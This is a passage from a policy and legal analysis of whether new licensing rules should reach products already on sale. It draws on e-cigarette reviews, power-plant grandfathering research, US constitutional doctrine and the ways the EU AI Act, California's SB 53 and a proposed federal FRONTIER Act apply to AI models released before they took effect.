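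Makers applied for nearly 6.7 million products by the deadline. The number was so large partly because each combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size counted as a separate product, and a small company mixing its own liquids could offer thousands of combinations. One company applied for four million, according to Vaping360's *Remember the PMTA List FDA Promised?*. Another later applied for about 17 million at once, and the FDA refused them all in a single letter in February 2023.

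A year after the deadline, the FDA had acted on about 93 percent of the applications, according to Healio's *FDA misses deadline for decision on e-cigarettes* (2021). That was much faster than the other reviews, but most of the decisions were not scientific. The FDA had denied just over 946,000 flavoured products for lack of evidence, CSP Daily News reported. Most of the other five million or so had failed earlier because their applications were incomplete. The agency had not yet authorised any e-cigarette.

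The few hundred thousand applications still pending mattered more to the public than the six million the FDA had already processed, because they included those for the biggest brands. The one-year grace period for these products had ended, but the FDA said its highest enforcement priorities were products with no pending application, so the major companies continued selling.

Juul, whose pods had been especially popular with teenagers, waited longest for a lasting decision. The FDA denied its application in June 2022, saying the company's data on chemicals leaking from the pods and possible DNA damage were insufficient and conflicting. A federal appeals court put the order on hold the next day. Within two weeks the FDA also suspended the order to re-examine the scientific issues, and it withdrew the denial in June 2024. In July 2025 it authorised Juul's device and its tobacco and menthol pods.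 Juul had stayed on sale for almost nine years after the 2016 rule took effect, and the denial was in force for only one day of that time.

Smaller companies disputed the standard for approval. A maker had to show that selling its product was "appropriate for the protection of the public health", a test that weighs the benefit for adult smokers against the risk of attracting young people. Several makers of flavoured liquids said the FDA had told them they might not need long-term studies, then rejected their applications for lacking such studies. The full Fifth Circuit agreed that the agency had changed its requirements.

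In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (April 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that conclusion. It held that the FDA's denials were sufficiently consistent with its earlier guidance, in which the agency had never promised that weaker evidence would be enough. The Court sent the case back on the narrower question of whether it mattered that the FDA had ignored the companies' plans for keeping their products away from young people.

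The makers' complaint is still partly fair as a criticism of the law's design. A company with a year to prepare an application cannot run a two-year study, and vague guidance makes it hard to know which study to run. But Upjohn made a similar complaint about Panalba, and in both disputes the statute had placed the burden of proof on the maker long before the final decision.

After Juul's authorisation, the FDA counted 39 authorised e-cigarette products. Many shops kept selling others illegally, particularly disposables imported from China. But the number of products submitted for authorisation fell from more than 17 million in fiscal 2021 to about 3,600 in fiscal 2024, according to FDA figures updated to 31 March 2026.

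### Which reviews moved fastest

The regimes counted different things, so the shares in the last column are only roughly comparable.

| Regime | Cutoff date | Rule for existing products | Number | Time taken | Share that left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | 28 May 1976 | High-risk types stayed on sale until the FDA called for applications | More than 170 high-risk types | 43 years | Unknown; 53 of 117 types needed approval by 2008 |
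| US industrial chemicals | 1979, when reviews of new chemicals began | Stayed on sale unless the EPA proved unreasonable risk | About 62,000 | Unfinished | Five restricted by 2009, under 0.01% |
| US pesticides | 1 November 1984 | Makers had to supply new data and pay fees | 613 groups of ingredients | 20 years for ingredients; products unfinished | 37% of groups |
| UK medicines | 1971 | Deemed licence, then review | About 39,000 | About 19 years to the European deadline | Nearly 60% by 1983, for all reasons |
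| US e-cigarettes | 15 February 2007 for exemption; 8 August 2016 for temporary sale | Application deadline, with sale during review | Nearly 6.7 million in on-time applications | One year for 93%; nearly five for Juul | Almost all, on paper |

The fastest reviews required companies to act to keep their products on sale. A pesticide company lost its registration if it did not send data, and an e-cigarette company had no right to sell if it did not apply. Chemical companies, however, could keep selling indefinitely without doing anything, and the same was largely true of device companies until the FDA called for applications.

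Deadlines helped when someone could enforce them. Congress gave the FDA a 1995 deadline for devices, and the agency missed it by 24 years with little consequence. A judge set the e-cigarette deadline after a lawsuit, and makers met it because their products would otherwise have become illegal. The pesticide law bound both the EPA and manufacturers and raised money through fees, which is probably why the EPA finished reviewing the ingredients after making so little progress before 1988.

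Grouping also saved a lot of work, because the EPA could assess an ingredient once instead of for every product that contained it. The FDA, by contrast, invited millions of separate e-cigarette applications. But grouping only postponed some of the work, and thousands of pesticide products were still waiting in 2022.

Five regimes are too few to separate these causes cleanly. E-cigarettes were also easier to refuse than heart valves or crop treatments, since no patient or harvest depended on a particular flavour. A review may be quick only because the regulator rejected incomplete paperwork. In the pesticide and British medicine reviews, most of the products that left the market seem to have done so because their makers stopped defending them, so the regulator never had to decide whether they were safe.

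## Should a new licence requirement reach existing products, and may it?

Most of these regimes gave existing products easier terms than new ones. Legislators had practical reasons, and some also thought it unfair to change the rules for a product that people were already making and using. Economists and lawyers have debated the fairness of this for decades, mostly in relation to old power plants. The Constitution is less of an obstacle than that debate might suggest, at least if a law controls only future sales.

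### Reasons to exempt existing products

When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, it created New Source Review, a permit programme that required new factories and power plants to install expensive pollution controls but exempted existing ones. According to Hsu (2006), supporters argued that owners had built their plants under the old rules, so a sudden change would frustrate their expectations and discourage investment. They also argued that installing the equipment while building a plant was cheaper than adding it later.

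Shavell (2007) generalizes the second point in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*. Adjusting to a new rule costs money, and the gain is often small because a product that complied with the old rule already provides much of the benefit. That argument is weaker if there was no old rule. Nobody had tested most of the industrial chemicals on sale in 1979, so testing one for the first time could have been very informative. The same is true of an AI model released before any law required an assessment.

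A regulator can also assess only so many products at once. If a licence requirement covers everything on sale from the first day, old products fill the queue and new ones, some of them better, have to wait. An AI regulator might need months before it could even start asking questions. In *Governing AI R&D*, a paper on the lawsuits that AI licensing might provoke, Mark and Scher (2025) point out that a federal agency normally needs clearance from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people. They say this can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. The agency might have to repeat the process whenever it updated its safety requirements, so they want Congress to exempt an AI regulator.

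A regulator's limited capacity is a good reason to review old products in stages, as the EPA did with pesticides, but it doesn't justify never reviewing them.

Users may lose more than the maker when a product disappears, so the FDA gave the makers of levothyroxine, the thyroid drug, extra time. A company that has built its software around one AI model would also need time to test another. How much users lose depends on the alternatives. Panalba's users lost very little, because they could still take tetracycline.

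Finally, an exemption can win votes for a law. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, called the exemption for old power plants "in some ways a way to buy the support of existing sources" (Harvey 2016). Strict standards for new plants let legislators put most of the burden on "unbuilt factories", according to Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation*. Unbuilt factories have no workers to object. If a law can't pass without an exemption, refusing the exemption may mean having no law.

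But owners who benefit from that bargain have a strong incentive to defend it later. In 1998 two senators introduced bills to end the exemption for power plants. One would have given existing units ten years to comply, but Congress passed neither, according to *Billboards and Big Utilities*, a Yale Law Journal article.

### Reasons to cover them

In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, a short version of his law review article on the "old–new division", Huber (1983) argued that Congress had created a double standard. For old risks, Congress generally used what he called standard setting, in which the agency has to find the problem, pay for the evidence and justify a rule. For new risks, it used screening, or licensing, which leaves the work and the cost to the company.

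The Supreme Court enforced this division in 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had wanted employers to prove that exposing workers to benzene, a cause of cancer, was safe. The Court held that OSHA first had to show a significant risk. Cost also counted for more in the rules for old risks. In 1981 the Court upheld a limit on cotton dust that OSHA estimated would still leave 15 percent of textile workers with a lung disease. A stricter limit would have cost the industry too much.

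Many products are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. Under Huber's double standard, such a product stays on the market if it is old and cannot enter if it is new. A maker will not submit even a perfectly safe new pesticide for review if testing costs $20 million and the maker expects to earn $19 million, so farmers keep using what they had before. Huber also described how the FDA banned a plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. The agency could not legally consider that glass bottles sometimes exploded, injuring tens of thousands of Americans a year.

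Huber thought screening was too strict, and he wanted agencies to compare each new product with the one it would replace. He did not conclude that regulators should license old products too. The double standard he described is therefore an argument for treating old and new products alike, which a legislature could do by tightening the rules for old products or relaxing them for new ones.

He also claimed new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than those they replace. Metal-on-metal hips are a counterexample, and frontier AI may be a bigger one. A newer model is usually more capable, so it could do more damage if misused. An exemption for older models might therefore cover the less dangerous ones, if the cutoff date were early enough.

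Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, answered the argument about reliance in a 1986 article on legal transitions. He treated a change in the law as one business risk among many. The government does not normally compensate a company when a competitor invents something better, and investors can protect themselves by spreading their money across many companies. Owners who expect an exemption also have little reason to prepare for stricter rules, for example by building a plant with room for pollution controls. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) sets out a framework for comparing grandfathering with other policies, such as compensating those who lose from a reform and taxing those who gain.

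Kaplow's reply works best if companies could see the change coming. Smith noted that two senators proposed a licensing system for advanced models in 2023, so AI developers had some warning. But a developer that expected a licence could not have known which tests it would require. A transition period would give it time to meet those requirements. Reliance seems a much weaker reason for a permanent exemption, because an owner can recover its investment in a few years and then has the same reason to comply as anyone else.

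Exemptions also affect competition. *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) argues that an exempt plant has an advantage over new ones, so it may stay open longer than it would have without any environmental regulation. The paper concludes that fairness cannot justify exemptions unless they are significantly limited. Smith warns that overly complex or broad AI rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. Exempting existing models would add to that danger, because an established developer could keep earning from its old models while a newcomer waited for its first licence.

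Existing power plants lost their exemption after a substantial modification. Nash and Revesz studied how the EPA applied this rule and what happened after the Bush administration relaxed it in 2002. They accept that the looser rule encouraged some useful modernisation, but argue that it discouraged other modernisation that would have happened under the stricter rule. However, under a strict rule, an owner may avoid an upgrade that would make a plant cleaner in order to keep its exemption. An AI developer could face a similar choice if fixing a safety flaw would end a model's exemption.

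Congress can also leave the transition rule to the agency. Scholars have mostly studied when transition relief is justified and largely ignored who should decide, according to *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* (Masur and Nash, 2010). An agency can adjust the rule as it learns more about the products, but it can also keep postponing a difficult decision, as the FDA did with e-cigarettes until a court intervened.

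### How an exemption can make pollution worse

Suppose a company's old plant costs $10 million a year to run. A new one would cost $6 million a year to run, plus $3 million a year to pay for its construction. Replacing the old plant would save the company $1 million a year and cut its emissions from 100 tonnes to 40.

Congress then requires equipment that reduces a plant's emissions to 10 tonnes. The equipment adds $2 million a year to the cost of a new plant. It would add $3 million to the cost of the old one, because retrofitting is harder.

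| Rule | Keeping the old plant | Replacing it | Cheaper choice | Yearly emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | $10 million | $9 million | Replace | 40 tonnes |
| New standard, old plant exempt | $10 million | $11 million | Keep | 100 tonnes |
| New standard for both | $13 million | $11 million | Replace | 10 tonnes |

With the exemption, the company keeps the old plant and emits more than twice what it would have if Congress had done nothing. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) explains that New Source Review could have raised pollution this way in the short run, because companies might keep older, dirtier plants in service longer or run them harder.

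A milder standard could have worked better here. If meeting it cost a new plant $500,000 a year and cut emissions to 20 tonnes, replacing the old plant would cost $9.5 million a year, so the company would replace it even with the exemption. A very strict standard achieves little if hardly anyone builds a plant that has to meet it. For this reason, Revesz and Westfahl Kong (2011) argue in *Regulatory Change and Optimal Transition Relief* that legislators should choose the standard and the transition rule together.

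The result depends on how much the company gains by replacing the plant. If replacement saved $3 million a year instead of $1 million, the company would replace the plant in all these cases. AI developers replace their main models often because customers want better ones, so an exemption would probably need to be very valuable to keep an old model in service. A long wait for a licence might discourage replacement more than the cost of the tests.

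### What happened at US power plants

Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022) tested the theory on coal-fired boilers in *Still your grandfather's boiler*. Revesz, one of the researchers, was already a well-known critic of exemptions. In an earlier book, he and Jack Lienke had called the exemption for existing power plants a tragic flaw in the Clean Air Act (Oren 2016, *Struggling for Context*).

New Source Review exempted large utility boilers if construction had begun before 18 September 1978. Other large utility boilers in practice needed a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases. A common type cost between $25 million and $150 million for a 100-megawatt boiler. Legislators had assumed that the exempt plants would close after about 30 years, but more than 40 percent of the coal boilers operating in 1977 were still operating in 2018.

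The researchers collected data on 1,238 boilers at 429 plants from 1985 to 2017, when 542 boilers retired. They compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, adjusting for age, size, type of owner, fuel prices and electricity demand. They also built a new dataset of state limits on sulphur dioxide, because a strict state rule could remove much of the benefit of the federal exemption.

On average, an exempt boiler ran for 787 more hours a year than a regulated one and emitted about two pounds more sulphur dioxide per megawatt of capacity for each hour it ran. It was 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year, a large effect given that only about 1.8 percent of the boilers retired in an average year. If exempt boilers retired at 1.8 percent a year and regulated ones at 3.3 percent, 58 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running after 30 years, compared with 37 of the regulated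 ones.

Bialek and colleagues estimated that, without the exemption, about 500 exempt boilers would have emitted roughly a third less sulphur dioxide in 1998. They valued the damage from the extra emissions at $65 billion that year, falling to slightly more than $10 billion by 2017 as other rules became stricter. These figures are rough because the researchers applied an estimate of the damage from one additional ton to more than a million tons. They acknowledge that this tends to overstate the total, but they also left out every other pollutant, which understates it.

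The main difficulty with the study is separating the effect of the exemption from the effect of age. The construction date decided which boilers were exempt, so exempt boilers are generally older than regulated ones. In the raw data, exempt boilers ran less and were more likely to have been retired. The main finding is the opposite, and it depends on adjusting correctly for age and other differences. The researchers think any remaining error probably leads them to underestimate the effect, since newer boilers are more efficient and should last longer. Smaller and industrial boilers had later cutoff dates, which helps to separate the two effects.

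The researchers also compared only boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, and tried a stricter definition of which ones were exempt. The effects were in the same direction but smaller. They warned that too few boilers from around the cutoff date had retired for them to learn much about survival from a narrow comparison. No complete federal list existed, so they had to work out many boilers' status from construction dates, sometimes by contacting the plants. Ohio and Pennsylvania, two big coal states, are missing from the sample because the researchers could not reliably match their rules to individual boilers. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) later published a version of the study in an economics journal, so the working paper's figures may not be final.

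Other research is mixed. In the working paper's literature review, one study modelled plant owners' decisions and found that an earlier Clean Air Act exemption had increased emissions and kept more old boilers in use. A study of several countries found that power plants retired later where the rules for old and new plants differed more. But a study of commercial printers and paint manufacturers found no significant link between New Source Review and the age of their facilities, possibly because complying cost these businesses less than a scrubber costs.

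Court documents in a case against Duke Energy, a large electricity company, show what an owner might do to keep an exempt plant. By the late 1980s, some of Duke's exempt plants were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000, the company replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers instead of scrapping the plants, and this cost several times the original price of the whole generating unit.

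The exemption probably kept many coal boilers in use longer, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The same effect may not occur with products that are cheap to make compliant or that people replace quickly.

### Past sales and future sales

Courts distinguish sharply between punishing a company for selling a product without a licence before the licensing law existed and requiring a licence only for future sales.

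In the leading case, *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), Barbara Landgraf had lost a workplace sexual harassment suit and was appealing when Congress passed a law that let people in her position seek damages. The Supreme Court refused to apply the new law to her employer's past conduct. If Congress has stated clearly how far back a law reaches, courts generally follow that. If it has not, they presume that Congress did not intend the law to apply where it would take away rights that a party had when it acted, increase the party's liability for past conduct or add new duties to completed transactions.

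The Court added that a law is not retroactive just because it upsets plans made under the old rules. A gambling ban, for example, hurts someone who has started building a casino, but it controls only future gambling. A law that required a licence to offer an AI model after a certain date would work the same way, even if the developer had trained and released the model years earlier.

A fine for having released that model without a licence would be retroactive. Congress could not make the earlier release a crime, because the Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, which punish acts that were legal at the time. It has more freedom with civil laws. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress make coal companies pay benefits to miners with black lung disease who had left the industry before the law passed. But in 1998 it struck down a law that made a former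 coal company pay for retired miners' health care, although the justices in the majority did not agree on why. A court could therefore strike down a law that imposes large payments for past conduct, even if Congress says explicitly that the law is retroactive.

Open-weight models fall in between. A developer that published a model's weights in 2025 has finished that transaction. A law requiring it to stop offering the download would regulate future conduct. But if a law made it pay for harm that other people later caused with copies they already had, a court would probably treat that as a new liability for the original release.

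A regulator might also refuse a licence because of how a developer trained its model before the law existed. In *Hawker v. New York* (1898), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred a doctor from practising because of an earlier felony conviction. It reasoned that the state was setting qualifications for practising medicine, not adding to his punishment. By analogy, Congress could probably make safe training a condition of a licence, especially if poor training practices made the model more dangerous now. The 1973 drug cases also support this view, because the Court let the FDA apply a 1962 standard to drugs that had been on sale for years.

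### Compensation for the owner

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay if it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. To decide this, courts usually weigh its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Mark and Scher do not analyse takings, but they note that a developer's investment in a model might support a claim.

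*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) resembles an AI developer's situation. Monsanto had given the EPA secret test data to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress let the agency use such data when considering competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets were property, but held that Monsanto's rights depended on when it had submitted the data. There was no taking of data submitted before 1972, when the law contained no clear promise of secrecy, or after the 1978 change, when the company knew the terms and accepted them in return for registration. Trade secrets submitted between those dates were covered by a legal promise of confidentiality, and breaking that promise could be a taking.

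On that reasoning, Congress could require AI developers to hand over test results or even model weights as a condition of a licence, provided the developers knew how the government would use this material. Material a developer had already shared under a promise of confidentiality would have more protection. Developers that gave the government early access to their models under a voluntary agreement could claim this protection if a later law opened the records from that access to competitors.

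*Monsanto* helps the government less if a company was selling its product lawfully before it needed permission. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that selling raisins across state lines was not a special benefit for which the government could make farmers give up part of their crop. But the Court distinguished *Monsanto*, which involved safety information about hazardous products. A licensing law also would not normally seize any part of what a developer makes.

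A law that only bans the sale of an existing product is hard to challenge as a taking. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders owned Native American artefacts containing eagle feathers, which had been obtained before federal law protected the birds. The Supreme Court let the government ban sales of the artefacts without compensation, because the traders could still keep, display or give away what they owned. An AI developer that lost the right to offer a model to the public could likewise keep the weights and apply for a licence. The developer would have a stronger claim if the law ordered it to delete the weights.

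Even if a developer won its claim, it would normally receive money and the restriction would stay in place. The Court held in *Monsanto* that a company could not stop the programme if it could sue the government for compensation afterwards. Takings law may therefore make it expensive to apply the requirement to some existing products, but would rarely prevent Congress from doing so.

### When the owner is entitled to a hearing

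The government must use fair procedures before it deprives anyone of property, which usually means giving them notice and a chance to be heard by an impartial decision-maker. Courts decide how much procedure to require by weighing the importance of the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government. The right applies only to people who have an interest that the law recognises.

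Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to find such an interest in an AI model that does not exist yet. But they warn that spending money before training could lead a developer to expect to be allowed to finish and release the model. They advise legislators to state exactly when any entitlement begins and to make licences lapse unless the developer renews them.

Their concern about early spending fits poorly with the main case they cite. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university did not renew a lecturer's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing, because he needed "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to the job and his contract gave him none after the year ended. A developer's spending shows that it hoped to release a model, but Roth's hope of renewal did not entitle him to a hearing. The spending seems more relevant to a claim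 for compensation.

A model already in use is a different case. The developer owns the weights and may hold trade secrets and copyrights, none of which depends on a licence. It has been free to offer the model to customers, but nobody promised that this freedom would last. If Congress ends that freedom for every developer at once, it probably owes none of them an individual hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court ruled that Denver's property owners had no right to individual hearings when the state raised all their valuations by the same percentage, because people affected by a general rule have to protect themselves through politics.

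A deemed licence would give the developer more protection than it had before. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might have been at fault. Mark and Scher infer that an AI company may be entitled to a hearing before it loses a licence. If Congress automatically licenses every existing model, it may also give every developer of those models the right to a hearing. Congress could limit that right by making the licence expire on a fixed date, because under *Roth* the developer would have no entitlement to the licence after that date.

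In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing later. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1908 for the seizure of spoiled food, and Mark and Scher argue that uncontrollable AI is far more dangerous than that. But the risk of a mistake also matters, and it is higher for AI. An inspector can usually tell whether food is rotten, whereas experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, which makes a hearing beforehand more useful. A court would probably want specific evidence about the model as well as a general argument about AI.

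### Free speech

A developer might also argue that a licence requirement violates the First Amendment. Mark and Scher consider the parts of a language model separately. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably not the weights, which instruct a machine and which people do not use to exchange ideas. They expect courts to protect the text that people produce with a model as the users' own speech.

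Their view of weights relies partly on *Bernstein*, a dispute over encryption software in which a federal appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only a computer uses. This is weak support, because the court withdrew that 1999 opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel, which never ruled. Weights might also get some protection because of what people do with them. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink are not speech. If the text that users produce with a model is their speech, a law that takes the model away could burden that speech too.

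Besides their argument about the weights, Mark and Scher argue that a licensing law could survive even if the First Amendment applied. A law that restricts speech because of its content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, while one that does not depend on content has to meet a lower standard. They expect AI licensing to include both kinds of rule. A test for dangerous behaviour might not depend on content, but a rule against giving instructions for biological weapons concerns the content of a model's answers.

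Mark and Scher still think such a rule could survive a court challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that those organisations were about to attack the United States. This precedent makes the argument about weapons fairly strong, but Mark and Scher concede that some judges may find the danger of losing control of an AI system too abstract.

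The burden of proof is a bigger problem for licensing. Mark and Scher explain that if a licence restricts speech on the basis of content, the law must provide clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts, and the government must justify any refusal. But under AI licensing as they describe it, the developer must show that its model is safe. A court that treated the scheme as a restriction on content could therefore shift the burden to the government, which would remove much of what makes a licence useful to a regulator. The government would do much better if it could persuade the court that its tests measured what a model could do, not the opinions it expressed.

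Existing models change the free-speech argument in two ways. People already use them to write and to find information, so a sudden ban would interrupt ongoing speech, and users as well as developers could challenge it. If the weights are public, a ban may also come too late to achieve much. In 1979 a federal court stopped The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A court might be reluctant to ban downloads of a model that thousands of people had already copied.

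For hosted models, Congress could reduce the risk by letting the service continue while the regulator considers the application. A slow review would then do less harm to speech because users would keep their access, but it would also leave a dangerous model available for longer.

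## Which duties in current AI laws and bills reach models already released?

No US law requires a licence to keep offering an old AI model, though a legislature could probably require one. Most of the pending bills have lighter requirements, under which developers would publish reports, follow safety plans, register or submit models for review. Whether a duty covers a model released before the law depends on what triggers it. A duty triggered by release does not cover models that are already out, while a duty that applies to every model a company has, or to running a model, applies regardless of release date. Several laws contain both kinds of duty, so an old model can be exempt from one clause and subject to another.

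### The European deadline for older models

Under Article 111(3) of the European Union's AI Act, a provider that placed a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to meet the act's requirements. Providers of newer models must comply from the start. "Placing on the market" means the first supply in the EU, so a model released in the United States in July 2025 and in the EU that September counts as new.

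The act requires providers to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties are not a licensing requirement, because providers do not have to apply for approval or wait for it.

A fixed deadline also makes it less important to decide when a model has changed. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat later training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so an update alone does not take away an old model's extra two years. But that extra time ends on the same day for every old model, whether or not the provider has updated it.

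The guidelines also cover duties that depend on how a developer trained its model. A provider of an old model does not have to retrain it, or make it unlearn data, where that is impossible. If information about the training data is no longer available, the provider can use its summary to explain the gap. A licensing law that required tests during training would need a similar substitute for models already trained.

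Older high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, get much easier terms. These systems may be built on a general-purpose model. Under Article 111(2), the act applies to a high-risk system from before the cutoff date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption has no end date for private users, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

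The original cutoff for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's proposal for the package tied the cutoff to the new start dates, which would also enlarge the exempt group, because a system launched in 2027 could count as existing. The proposal did not change the August 2027 deadline for general-purpose models.

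A company could therefore have to bring an old general-purpose model into compliance while a hiring tool built on it stayed exempt from the high-risk rules.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks from their frontier models. The duty applies regardless of when a model came out, so it covers a frontier model released in 2025 if the developer still has it.

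A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A developer that released a model in 2025 and has not modified it since does not have to publish a report on it.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides that a modification is big enough to require a report, so the developer in effect writes its own test. Having to publish and follow that test provides some protection, but two companies could make the same change to similar models and reach different answers.

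New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has closely resembled California's law since legislators amended it in early 2026. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as "closely related State frontier-safety statutes". Illinois will require audits from 2028. If the auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, the audits will presumably extend to every model the framework covers, however old.

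Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the main duties for frontier developers in the Great American AI Act, a draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed, largely mirror those in the state laws.

### The FRONTIER Act, clause by clause

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no general clause on existing models, so whether a duty applies to them depends on that duty's wording. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer is a company that "has trained" one or has started to. Neither definition mentions a release date, so neither excludes models already released.

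Most existing models do not need the release report required by section 4(d). A frontier developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a frontier model that is "new or includes a substantial modification". The report covers the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. A model released the day before the law took effect would need no report unless its developer substantially modified it.

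The safety framework in section 4(a) covers existing models. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that applies to "each frontier model of such developer". The framework must explain how the company assesses whether each model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it uses the results to decide whether to deploy the model. The company has already made that decision for its older models, but complying with the framework would still mean assessing them, and the results might give it a reason to withdraw one. But the company would review its own models under its own thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set.

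An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer was following the framework. The developer would have to keep the auditor's report for as long as one of its frontier models "is deployed", plus five years. Under that wording, deployment continues after release, which supports applying the rest of the act to models already released.

Section 4(k) goes further by barring a large frontier developer from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. "Operate" plainly includes running an old hosted model for existing customers. This is the closest the bill comes to licensing existing models, since the company must meet these conditions before it may operate them. But the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and section 4(k) gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse it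 because a model is dangerous. The specific penalty for operating without a current statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for a company that by definition has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years.

The duty to report incidents also applies regardless of when a model was released. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control, within 72 hours if it involves any of its frontier models, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally.

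Under section 5, the biggest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government. The assessor would examine the developer's framework and risk controls and report at least every six months. It would have to issue an extra report within seven days if new information, or abilities that emerged after an assessment, undermined its conclusions. This comes fairly close to retroactive review, because an assessor could find that controls on an old model had become inadequate. However, the assessor could not withdraw the model, only recommend changes and, in urgent cases, refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

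Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary change the coverage thresholds by regulation, and a change applies "only with respect to obligations arising on or after its effective date". The Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, so a change could release models and companies from the law but could not bring new ones in. The clause therefore mainly stops a developer from using a higher threshold to escape a duty that arose earlier, such as an overdue report, rather than protecting existing models.

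If the Under Secretary raised the computing threshold to 10²⁷ operations, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would stop being a frontier model, and its developer would owe no further framework, registration or incident reports for it. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the threshold. Those advances are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing, but the bill does not allow the Under Secretary to do so.

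### When the FRONTIER Act's duties would start

The starting dates matter too. Suppose the July text had become law on 1 July 2027:

- **1 July 2027:** release reports begin, because section 4(d) has no start date of its own and a federal law normally takes effect on enactment.
- **28 December 2027:** the Under Secretary's criteria for a substantial modification are due.
- **1 July 2028:** large developers must have a framework in place, hire an auditor and register.
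- **Probably 2029:** the biggest developers must have hired a verification organisation, because they get a year after the government licenses the first one that can take on the work.

For the first six months, developers would have to report on substantial modifications without official criteria for recognising them. The reports might also contain little detail for the first year. They have to include risk assessments carried out under the developer's framework, but the federal framework would not yet be due.

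This schedule gives a developer only a modest reason to hurry a release, because the exemption covers only one of several duties. A developer that released a model on 30 June would avoid the report, but the model would still come under the framework a year later.

For some old models, the developer's size matters more than the release date. Only large developers must have a framework, undergo an audit and register, and a company is large only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A start-up that had spent $600 million could have trained a frontier model before the law. If it left the model unchanged, its main duty would be to report incidents.

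An old model can also fall outside these duties if somebody else runs it. A cloud company that hosts another firm's open-weight model, and has never trained a frontier model, is not a frontier developer under the bill. The registration clause applies only to large frontier developers, so its use of the word "operate" does not extend it to such a company.

### Why "substantial modification" decides so much

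A company might update a hosted model many times a year, so existing models will soon lose their exemption if a small change counts as a substantial modification. But if almost nothing counts, an old model could become far more capable and still be exempt.

The FRONTIER Act defines the term as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are a new fine-tuning capability, the release of model weights and a new feature. The definition is slightly circular because a change counts only if it requires an assessment, and the Under Secretary's criteria would have to specify which changes require one.

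A more serious problem is that the definition concerns how a company deploys a model, and a model can gain dangerous abilities through further training without any change in deployment. The bill's rules for counting operations list "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which implies that further training is a substantial modification. The Under Secretary could rely on that wording, or decide that a retrained version is a "new" model, a term the bill doesn't define. A developer could reply that Congress had defined substantial modification and that further training didn't fit the definition.

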